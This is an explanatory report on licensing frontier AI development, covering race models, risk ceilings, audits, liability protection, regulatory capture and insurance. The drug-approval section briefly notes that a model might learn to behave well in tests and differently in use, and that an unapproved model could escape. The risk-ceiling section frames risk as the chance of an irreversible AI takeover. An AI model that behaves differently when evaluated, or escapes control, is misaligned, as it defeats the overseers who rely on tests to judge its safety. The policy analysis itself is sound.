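Gan measures danger as a monthly rate called the hazard. If the hazard adds up to *H* over the whole period, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). The value of a month, *V*, is how much *H* falls when all the companies take a month longer.

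If only one of the three companies takes a month longer, *H* falls by *V*/3, because the other two have not slowed down. The delay lowers that company's expected payoff by 0.25% because its profits arrive later, and by about 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. It therefore accepts the delay only if *V*/3 is above 2.75%, so *V* must be above about 8.3%. If all three delay together, none falls behind and *H* falls by the whole of *V*, so the delay is worthwhile to them if *V* is above 0.25%.

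With *N* companies and a monthly discount rate of *r*, the smallest *V* at which a competing company accepts another month is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1) × *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*)

and under a rule that binds all of them it is just *r*. Each month of delay saves less than the one before, so competing companies stop slowing down much sooner than they would under a common rule.

| Gan's scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
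|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative judgments rather than measurements. They come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. Gan chose *κ* so that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability. The first row is therefore an assumption, and the other rows follow from it.

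The direction of the result is more robust than its size. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%. But if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, the companies would not race at the assumed speed for any value of *κ*. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median risk estimates are only 5% to 10%, although those are not for a race at full speed, which should be riskier.

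The 69-month figure also depends on computing power doubling every six months whatever the companies do. By the end they would have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, and they probably wouldn't keep buying chips at that rate while their models barely improved. The common rule isn't necessarily the best one for the public, because it maximizes the companies' profits without accounting for the harm to everyone else or what customers lose by waiting.

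### Fewer rivals or a bigger prize

Gan's formula can show when limiting entry would help. Cutting the number of companies from three to two lowers the minimum *V* from 8.3% to 5.0%, and in the main version of the model no increase in the prize could fully undo this. That version assumes the total danger doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds its own danger, two companies would race as fast as three once the prize rose from 3*B* to 4*B*, but the probability of a catastrophe would still be about 60% instead of 75% because there would be fewer companies.

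A license that doubled both the prize and the value of staying in business would change nothing in this model, because each company would have twice as much to lose in a catastrophe but also twice as much to gain by winning. If the license doubled only *B*, the minimum *V* would fall to about 5.8%. A license therefore slows the race most if it lets every holder earn good profits, and least if most of the extra profit goes to the winner.

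*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) restates a model by Tan that shows why the runner-up's profit matters. In an example with invented numbers, the market is worth $2 billion, and the first company to finish pays $1 billion and gets 90% of the market. There is a 10% chance of a disaster, which would leave the market worthless and cost each company $20 billion. A company then expects to lose about $1.4 billion by going first and $1.8 billion by going second, so it goes first. The expected cost of the disaster is the same in both cases, so it does not affect the choice, however large it is. But if the second company got 30% of the market, going first would lose about $1.7 billion and going second $1.5 billion, so neither company would want to go first.

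Officials could reduce the reward for being first by licensing later applicants on the same terms as the first and never granting a period of exclusive sales. Patents, by contrast, reward the first inventor in order to speed up invention.

### One company's restraint, and audits for all

In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone reduces the probability of a catastrophe only about a quarter as much as a common rule does. If one of the three companies cut its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%.

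On 29 September 2026, the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This accord, the industry's latest commitment, does not cover the speed of development. As Gan describes it, each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though its text suggests that lawmakers might later turn these steps into law.

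In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because a company still gains as much as before from finishing early. Audits could lower the risk by making companies put more into safety. If every company had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research instead of 5%, the probability of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule with the same share devoted to safety, the probability would be 4%.

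The companies offset some of the gain by racing faster, but the model probably exaggerates this effect. In the model, they use the remaining 75% of their computing power to improve capability and none to serve customers, because revenue during the race does not count toward their payoff. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their chips.

A license that only made the accord's audits compulsory would have the same weakness. But a license that officials can refuse reduces the reward for rushing. If a developer saves a month by cutting tests, and officials send half of such applications back for two more months of work, the developer saves no time on average. This holds only for the activity that needs the license, so a developer that needs one only for release can still race in-house.

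Officials can also use licenses to set a common pace of development, without competitors having to agree on one. The companies that signed the accord plan to meet regularly to set standards, which may already raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement on how fast to develop AI would raise more.

### When two developers hold back by choice

In Gan's model, each company chooses a pace once and keeps to it, so none can slow down on condition that the others do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, between zero and the firms' top speed of 1. There is no risk until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. From then on, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* while it develops at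 full speed, and shrinks at rate *β* while its rival does.

If the risk is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety, the firms' behavior depends on two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. The first is how much faster both firms' profits grow if they race than if they keep pace with safety, and they race when the risk is below it. The second is the growth a firm gets from its own extra speed. When the risk is above it, a leading firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Between the cutoffs, racing and holding back are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

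For example, *α* might be 20% a year and *β* 15%, with safety advancing at half the firms' top speed. The cutoffs are then 2.5% and 10% a year. At a risk of 5%, both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own.

Licensing can work much more easily in this middle range than in Gan's model. Each firm already wants to hold back if its rival does, so officials only have to make each firm confident that the other is holding back. They don't need penalties large enough to outweigh the whole prize.

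Holding back could be difficult if developers keep their best models in-house. Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. When the risk is moderate, holding back is stable only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. A license that required developers to report in-house models promptly could therefore slow the race even if officials never refused a license, provided that rivals learned enough from the reports to trust each other.

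A license would work against this if it made capability more profitable. If it raised *α* to 25%, the cutoffs would rise to 5% and 12.5%, and firms that could have held back together at a risk of 4% a year would race. Faster safety research lowers the cutoffs, to 1.25% and 5% if *α* is 20% and safety advances at three-quarters of top speed. License fees could pay for such research. Kapelko suggests a voluntary version, in which an intermediary helps developers share resources, spends its fees on safety research and excludes any developer that tries to avoid paying.

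These results depend on there being only two firms, with equal ability. If a third developer outside the licensing system kept racing, the other two would have little reason to hold back.

### A monthly limit on risk

A license could also limit the danger directly. The AI Futures Project proposes giving outside assessors the same access to a company as its employees. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company's work in the coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would require a weighted average of these estimates to stay below a ceiling, for example 1% a month.

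If three companies each ran a risk of 1% a month, their combined risk over 18 months would be about 42%. This is close to the 40% that the AI Futures Project, in its example, treats as achievable while staying ahead of China. The project calls the ceiling enormously high by ordinary standards, since American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

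A company at its ceiling can go faster only by making its work safer. It might choose a less efficient design that people can understand more easily, or watch its in-house models more closely. Such precautions would then help it compete, which they would not do under a simple speed limit. The total risk still depends on the number of license holders. Six companies at 1% a month would create a risk of about 66% over the same period, so officials would have to divide a fixed total among the companies or limit their number.

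The main difficulty is measuring the risk. If three equally weighted assessors estimate it at 0.2%, 0.5% and 5% a month, the average is 1.9%, and a company that two of them consider safe has to stop. The company would have a strong incentive to attack the third assessor's methods. The AI Futures Project accepts that companies would put pressure on assessors, that a hostile government could abuse such subjective judgments, and that a monthly limit may not encourage research whose benefits come only later. It also offers cruder rules that are easier to check. For example, companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish.

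Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether officials could enforce a risk ceiling and also promise to delay development by no more than 12 months, roughly the time a foreign rival might need to catch up. The scenario is the same as before, with a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. This would take about 17 months if they used all the computing power and were as productive as Gan assumes.

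The companies have 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Gan also describes a plan that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The companies spend the first year only on safety research and then develop their models along the original path, a year late. Their computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

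At that minimum productivity, the plan lowers the probability of a catastrophe to 8%. But customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another plan reduces the value customers receive by about 4% over five years, though by about half in the first two.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so any license condition leaves something uncertain. A risk ceiling leaves the length of the delay uncertain. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, staying under the ceiling by slowing down alone takes 25 extra months instead of 12, and officials would be under great pressure to raise the ceiling. Minimum shares of computing power for safety research fix the dates but leave the risk uncertain. If safety research achieves nothing, they increase the probability of a catastrophe by about 5 percentage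 points, because companies spend longer running dangerous models.

### Rules that drive a developer out

Strict conditions can also end the race for some companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a single AI provider whose customers compete with each other. It covers ordinary failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes. These failures cost the customers money, so they will pay more for a safer AI model. But they bargain over the price, so the provider gets only part of the benefit of its safety work and may do too little of it.

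In this model, a minimum safety standard raises total spending on safety or, at worst, leaves it unchanged. Customers do less safety work when the provider does more, but never so much less that the product becomes more dangerous. However, the provider will leave the market if the standard costs more than its profit. If it earns $10 billion before safety costs, it will accept a rule that costs it $4 billion but not one that costs $12 billion. Tsoy suggests that subsidies for safety work could keep the provider in the market, although taxpayers would have to fund them.

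Whether losing a developer is bad depends on who remains. The loss could slow the race if several others are still at the frontier, as in Gan's model, but if the developer was the only one, customers lose the product altogether. The company that leaves is not necessarily the least careful. If a license costs every developer $1 billion, a small cautious company may give up before a large careless one.

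Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which makes the rule look more effective than it would be in practice. If officials miss some violations, a company that ignores the standard saves money and can charge less than a rival that follows it.

### Foreign and unlicensed rivals

All of these schemes are weaker if some developers don't need a license. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that bank supervision works because banks cannot escape it, since they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its model for anyone to download. American officials have no authority over developers in other countries and cannot easily monitor them, because a data center that trains an AI model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. Koonin concludes that rules that slow only Western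 developers would give away a strategic advantage.

The threat to leave is less convincing from leading companies than from small ones. Koonin writes that for a determined developer "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice," but staying at the frontier costs more than $1 billion a year. A company that moved abroad would still want American customers, and a law could require a license to sell in the United States wherever the seller is based. A company that published its model would give up much of the income from it. Koonin does see merit in something like bank examiners for AI, with continuous access to developers and the power to make them fix problems early, as long as nobody expects the examiners to control AI development worldwide.

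Foreign governments are harder to deal with, because they may want their own companies to race. The AI Futures Project puts China four to eight months behind the United States. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Slower American progress would therefore slow China too. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by other states, so if they won the race, China might get the same model soon afterward. Time spent on better security could leave the United States further ahead.

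A year is still far less than the 51 extra months of Gan's common rule. With delay limited to 12 months, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe only to 47%. If China depends less on American work than the AI Futures Project believes, there may be only six months to spare. To meet the risk ceiling, safety research would then have to be at least 72%, rather than 57%, as productive as Gan assumes.

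Licensing becomes harder to enforce as training costs fall. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, note that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in eight and a half years, and far more people could afford one than officials could police. They estimated in the GPT-4 era that one of the best freely available language models had cost less than $1 million to train. In their view, licensing would gain a few years at most.

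This objection is strong against using licenses to keep a dangerous ability from everyone forever, but weaker against licensing the frontier, where new models remain expensive even as old ones get cheaper. A delay of a few years may also help a lot. In Gan's model, nearly all the benefit of a common rule comes from about four extra years to learn how to make the final models safe. If researchers learned little in that time, the delay would help much less.

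### Concentrated power

Licensing could make the race safer by reducing the number of developers and still do more harm than good, because the remaining developers would be so powerful. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that anyone with full access to a very capable model has a great advantage over people who can use it only through a restricted service. Licensing would keep full access within a few companies. Everyone else who wanted power or money would then try to steal the models, train their own, or gain influence at the companies or the agencies that oversee them. The board that issued the licenses might become the most powerful group in the world.

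Narayanan and Kapoor add that when thousands of products depend on the same model, one security flaw affects them all. Similarly, if most employers used the same system to screen applicants, they could all wrongly reject the same person. With fewer developers, accidents could therefore be less likely but affect more people.

Some of this concentration would exist without licensing, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the leading ones already keep full access to their models to themselves. Licensing would add to it mainly if officials capped the number of licenses or made them very expensive. They could instead set the same conditions for every applicant and help smaller ones pay for tests. But that would let in more rivals and lose some of the caution that comes from having fewer.

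Howard would rather regulate how people use AI, arguing that a model cannot do harm until someone uses it. The Hugging Face breach weakens this argument against licensing development, because rules for customers would not have covered OpenAI's own test.

Howard also wants open models, so that many more people can find and fix dangers. Gan's model unexpectedly supports openness too, but for a different reason. If every company published its findings about capability immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But a company that published even a few months late would regain some of its lead, and foreign rivals could read everything. Published findings could also help people misuse AI, a danger the model leaves out.

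## When official approval replaces the developer's own care

Licensing can slow the race between developers and still make some of them less careful. Once officials approve a model, its developer may stop looking for dangers that the official tests leave out. The developer may also lose less after an accident, because customers and courts can blame the agency that approved the model. How much this matters depends largely on how strict the standard is and on what approval protects the developer from.

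### Minimum standards that become ceilings

A minimum standard gives developers no direct reason to take less care, since a developer that already exceeds it can keep doing so. That developer cuts back only if the license also reduces what it would lose in an accident or what it gains by being safer than its rivals.

Without a license, the developer with $50 billion to lose from a disaster would spend about $1.6 billion on care, leaving a 2% chance of one. If official approval would spare it half of that loss, because regulators would take much of the blame, it would want to spend only about $0.9 billion. A license that requires $1 billion of care would then make it spend exactly $1 billion, and the chance of a disaster would rise to 3.7%. But a rival with only $15 billion to lose would have spent only $0.4 billion without the license, so the same standard would make it safer.

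| Chance of a disaster | No license | License requiring $1 billion of care | License requiring $2 billion of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful developer | 2.0% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Less careful developer | 6.7% | 3.7% | 1.4% |

The best argument for a mandatory minimum is that it makes the least careful companies more careful. With one careful developer and one careless one, the $1 billion standard lowers the chance of at least one disaster from 8.5% to 7.2%. But with two careful developers and one careless one, it raises the chance slightly, from 10.4% to 10.6%. A standard above $1.6 billion makes all of them safer, so the danger comes from standards below what the most careful companies already do. Officials could easily set a standard that weak if they choose a level that every company says it can meet.

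Approval can also remove the reward for being safer than the competition. Some customers will pay more for a safer model if they can tell which one it is, but a certificate that every developer holds doesn't help them tell. This matters less for a bank or hospital that runs its own tests before buying. Officials could preserve the reward by publishing a score instead of a pass.

It is harder for a developer to do only the minimum under a vague rule than under a precise one, because it can't be sure what the minimum is. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to run a particular test. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they soon go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with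 principles, having regulators and outside experts closely watch how developers apply them, and adding more rules as knowledge improves. This approach assumes that officials can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. If they can't judge those practices, developers will decide for themselves what the principles require.

### Legal protection for approved products

Approval shifts the most blame when the law makes it a defense in court. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law generally stops patients from suing under state law over the safety of a medical device that has passed the strictest review of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient's claim against a drug maker stand even though the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. A drug maker that learns of a new danger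 therefore risks lawsuits if it waits for the FDA to act, while the maker of such a device has less to fear from them. Lawmakers could likewise decide whether an AI license is a defense.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes legal protection as a reward for meeting a higher standard. A government commission would license private bodies, as the FRONTIER Act would license assessors. Each body would write its own safety standards, and a developer could choose a body and apply to it for certification. The body would then audit the developer every year. As long as the developer stayed certified, people harmed by someone who misused its models could not sue it under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries.

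Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the power grid. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone, and Ball argues that nobody could run a phone company if such suits were allowed. Without some protection from lawsuits, judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first AI safety standards, one case at a time. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half of the money awarded, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. The comparison with telephones is weaker for the most dangerous kinds of misuse, because an AI developer can train its model not to give advice on building a biological weapon, while a phone company has no way to keep such advice off its network.

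The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. OpenAI would therefore presumably have remained liable for a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own test.

How much caution the protection removes depends on the law it replaces. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, so any precaution that prevents harm reduces what it owes. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, so taking more than reasonable care doesn't reduce its damages. But nobody knows what counts as reasonable until a jury decides, so a developer may do extra in case the jury expects more. Ball considers this uncertainty a serious burden on the industry, but it also encourages caution, and a certificate would remove it. For example,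 a developer might expect a $100 million system for detecting misuse to save it $300 million in lawsuits. Once certified, the developer would have no legal reason to buy the system unless its private regulator required it.

Ball suggests a narrower version that would protect developers only in incidents below some limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above the limit, the protection could disappear, or courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims showed otherwise. If the protection disappeared, developers would still face liability for the disasters people fear most, though they could not pay more than they own. Somebody would have to estimate the damage before any trial, which Ball admits would be difficult.

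Because certification is voluntary, it attracts the developers with the most to gain from it. A company that expects $300 million a year in claims would accept a standard that costs $200 million to meet, while one that expects $20 million in claims would stay out. Careless developers may be the most eager to join, which is useful if the standard makes them more careful but harmful if they find a lenient regulator that protects them from claims for little effort.

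To guard against lenient regulators, Ball would let the government revoke a private body's license for negligence, which would strip all its clients of their protection. Developers would then have good reason to avoid a body that also certified careless rivals. But officials might hesitate to revoke the license of a body that most of the industry used, so developers could feel safest choosing the same body as everyone else. Acharya and Yorulmazer found the same weakness in banking.

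### Safety work aimed at the examiner

A developer that fears accidents as much as ever can still become less safe if getting approval uses up its safety staff's time. The first of four short stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this. A safety researcher called Alice wants to keep studying a new model whose capabilities worry her, although it has passed the standard checks. But the regulator is holding up the release because the model has become slightly worse at recognizing people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. Her manager tells her to work only on that problem or lose her job, even though everyone involved knows the rules are out of date.

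The post compares this with institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people. It argues that regulators will almost certainly target the wrong things, because nearly every theorist has a different theory of AI safety.

The damage depends on whether the company can hire more people. Suppose approval occupies 30 of a developer's 100 safety researchers, and half of that work is useful for safety anyway. The company then has to hire 15 more to be as safe as before. A company that spends billions on chips can afford 15 salaries, though it may struggle to find 15 people as good as Alice. The company might also have stopped her search without any law. Before the regulator objected, she and a colleague had spent three months between them without finding anything dangerous, and her manager's boss was losing patience.

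In the second story, officials refuse computing power for a harmless experiment in interpretability, which is research into how models work internally, while large AI companies and defense contractors win approval by filling in a form designed with them in mind. The story is a strong objection to ControlAI's scheme, which sets a low threshold for data centers, but a weak one to a license that starts at 10^26 operations, because few such experiments would come near that number.

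In the third story, the United States shuts down its AI companies after a frightening film. Researchers move to India and Australia, China carries on, and within four years the danger is back, now in countries that care less about safety. According to the post, events probably wouldn't follow this exact course, and the researchers leave because of a ban, whereas careful companies could get a license. Drug regulation gives some reason to doubt that strict rules always lose out to lax ones. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that European regulators long demanded less evidence than the FDA but moved toward American standards over time. They still consider international agreement more important for AI than for drugs, because harm from a model can spread across borders.

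In the last story, a licensing law ends useful open models, and three companies come to make more than half of everything manufactured in the United States. This story and the third can't both come true, because the leading American companies disappear in the third. The post says that some of its stories are mutually exclusive by design.

They show several ways regulation could raise the risk of a catastrophe, but they give little reason to think it usually would. The post does not weigh these harms against the disasters a license might prevent. Lawmakers can also avoid some of the harms fairly easily, for example by setting a high threshold and not banning AI outright. Alice's problem is harder to avoid, because rules for a technology that changes this fast will nearly always be somewhat out of date.

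### How well drug approval fits frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell examine the FDA's approval of new medicines, the most popular model for an AI license. They define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator makes a company run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on.

These two powers reinforce each other. A drug company follows the FDA's rules on testing because it can't sell the drug without the results. The FDA usually wants more evidence than the company would gather on its own, so the official standard leads the company to test more instead of becoming a ceiling on its testing.

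Drug companies also have a lasting reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, because their newest drugs, still under patent, earn the most. A company caught misleading officials about one drug may wait longer for a decision on the next. Frontier AI developers should have much the same incentive, because better models soon replace old ones and a developer would need approval from the same officials again within months. But a developer can satisfy officials without being safe if the officials' tests miss the real danger.

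The other conditions that make drug approval work are mostly weaker in AI.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | One molecule | A model that its developer updates and its users can modify |
| Companies that officials can identify | Mostly well known | Leading developers are known, but many others adapt and deploy their models |
| Known harms that tests can measure | Often, as with liver damage | No established signs that a model could cause a catastrophe |
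| Testing that officials can see | Companies need official clearance before human trials | Developers hold most of the evidence |
| Development that officials can see | Hard to hide | Large training runs may be visible to data centers, but later changes are easier to hide |

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and knowing what to test for. Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and, with enough patients in a trial, can estimate how often a drug causes it, but nobody has a large sample of AI catastrophes. Testers can try to make a model misbehave in scenarios they have thought of, but they may miss the worst danger. Before the 2008 crisis, financial regulators' stress tests similarly left out a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model might also learn to behave well in tests and differently in use.

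Economic models of drug approval usually assume that the regulator sees every experiment. An AI developer could instead repeat a test in private and submit only the best result. If a dangerous model passes a test one time in five by luck, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The requirement to report every test, including abandoned ones, is therefore essential to approval.

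Even the FDA has trouble making companies test a drug once they are selling it. Companies whose drugs it approved in 2008 promised 85 further studies, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those promises. An AI regulator that approved a model on condition that its developer finish testing later would probably have the same trouble, and would lose much of its leverage at release. It would also start with far fewer staff than bank regulators, who had more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

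An unapproved drug also does little harm sitting on a shelf, whereas an unapproved model can still be stolen or escape.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. The FDA's powers took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but review before sale came only in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that new drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could similarly learn from registration and incident reports before they start to approve models. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned enough.

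### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Under most proposals, outside assessors would do much of the checking, and often the developer would choose and pay them. An assessor that writes a harsh report could then lose the client. Measuring how much this distorts reports is hard because it requires knowing what an honest assessor would have written.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed official certification, which they could lose for false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would typically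 have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 factories in two industrial regions to new rules for two years.

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
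- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at factories still under the old system, to check the auditors' honesty. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, and 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below it. When the engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of their readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

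The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But auditors under the new rules still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than at the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which risked the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the average difference also comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the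 reduction to about 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor who depended on being rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency. The results evidently convinced the regulator, which, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, reformed the whole system in 2015 and required random assignment.

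An AI regulator could easily copy the central pool. Random assignment would be harder. The experiment had 42 audit firms working in its first year, but few organizations can test a frontier model, and some of them may also want work from its developer. A second assessor could repeat some tests without warning, but only if both assessors had full access to the same version of the model. Repeating a test would show whether the first assessor had reported the result honestly, but not whether the test itself was any good, which is rarely in doubt when engineers measure particulates in a chimney.

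Honest reports also changed the factories' behavior because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cited about a quarter of the factories for violations and had water or electricity cut off at about 10% of them. An honest report on an AI model would have much less effect if the developer could release the model anyway.

### An industry-funded standards body

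Regulators can come to depend on an industry, just as private auditors do, and end up serving the companies they regulate instead of the public. Economists call this regulatory capture. It can happen without bribes, because companies can provide an agency's funding and information and its staff's future jobs. Over time, the staff may also come to see problems as the companies do.

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new regulator in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The regulator would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the scheme would become a license, and a model would have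 to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on the board, but the industry would probably provide most of the money.

Other technology executives soon supported the idea, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan within three days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency with the power to block releases from the day it opened, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. The bill Anthropic circulated that autumn was milder, since it would have required the government to ask a judge to block a release.

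Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical blog post, argues that developers would have influence over the new body because they would pay for it and help write its first tests, which would help decide which models it covers. The post reports that FINRA received $958.8 million of its $1.62 billion operating revenue in 2024 from regulatory fees on its members. It also cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read all of FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found only 18 in which it had punished investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch considered the bankers' self-regulation a failure, though the low number doesn't prove capture, since the bankers may have broken few rules.

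Industry money is less of a problem if a company can't withhold it. The FDA also collects large fees from drug companies, but a company that dislikes a decision can't take its drug to another agency. A levy that Congress fixed by formula would give developers little more influence than a tax does. The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan is riskier. If five developers paid equal shares and one left over a harsh review, the body would lose a fifth of its budget, and the developer could release its model anyway. Gujarat's auditors were in a similar position before the reform. The body has more reason to avoid offending developers the longer the voluntary stage lasts.

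The tests may matter even more than the money. Hassabis would have the new body consult developers on its first tests and "eventually" build its own, which developers would not see in advance. A developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass without making the model safer. The body could use some secret tests from the start, even crude ones, and replace them as its staff gained experience.

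Tech Trenches would pay for the body with public money and write the method for setting its threshold into law or public regulations. It would also hire engineers away from the developers so that the body did not have to borrow their expertise. These engineers might keep shares in their old employers or hope to return to them. Ball suggests making such people sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards of private regulators, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Each rule would make capture less likely but would also leave fewer people to hire, because most experts work for the companies the body would examine.

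## What insurance shows, for licensed insurers and for compulsory cover

An insurer that examined an AI developer would lose its own money if the developer caused an accident, which would give it a reason to be strict that an industry-funded regulator lacks. Lawmakers could use this incentive by making insurance a condition of an AI license, as American law already does for nuclear power plants. But insurers are licensed companies too, and they have often taken risks that their regulators measured badly. Licensed AI developers and the insurers that examine them might do the same.

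### Licensed insurers and guaranty funds

An American insurer needs a license from each state where it sells policies. It must hold enough capital for the risks it takes, and if its capital falls too low, state officials step in and can eventually take over the company. Under European rules, insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in two hundred.

If an insurer fails anyway, a state guaranty fund pays its customers' claims up to a limit. NBER's *State Guaranty Funds Encourage Insurers to Take Excessive Risks* (1997) likens these funds to federal deposit insurance. Most collect money only after a failure, by charging surviving insurers in proportion to their premiums. A reckless insurer therefore pays no more than a careful one of the same size, and customers have little reason to avoid it.

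States passed their guaranty fund laws at different times between 1969 and 1982, so Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997), in *Guaranty funds and risk-taking*, could compare insurers before and after each law. Federal deposit insurance is harder to study because it began everywhere at about the same time. The paper's 1996 draft reports that property and liability insurers held riskier investments after the laws passed, but the increase was statistically significant only for stock insurers, which shareholders own. Policyholders own mutual insurers, and they have less to gain from risky investments because the money might be needed to pay their own claims. Wells, Epermanis and colleagues found a similar difference among life insurers in the 1980s, when managers of stock companies were more likely than those of mutuals to back guaranteed pension contracts with shares and junk bonds.

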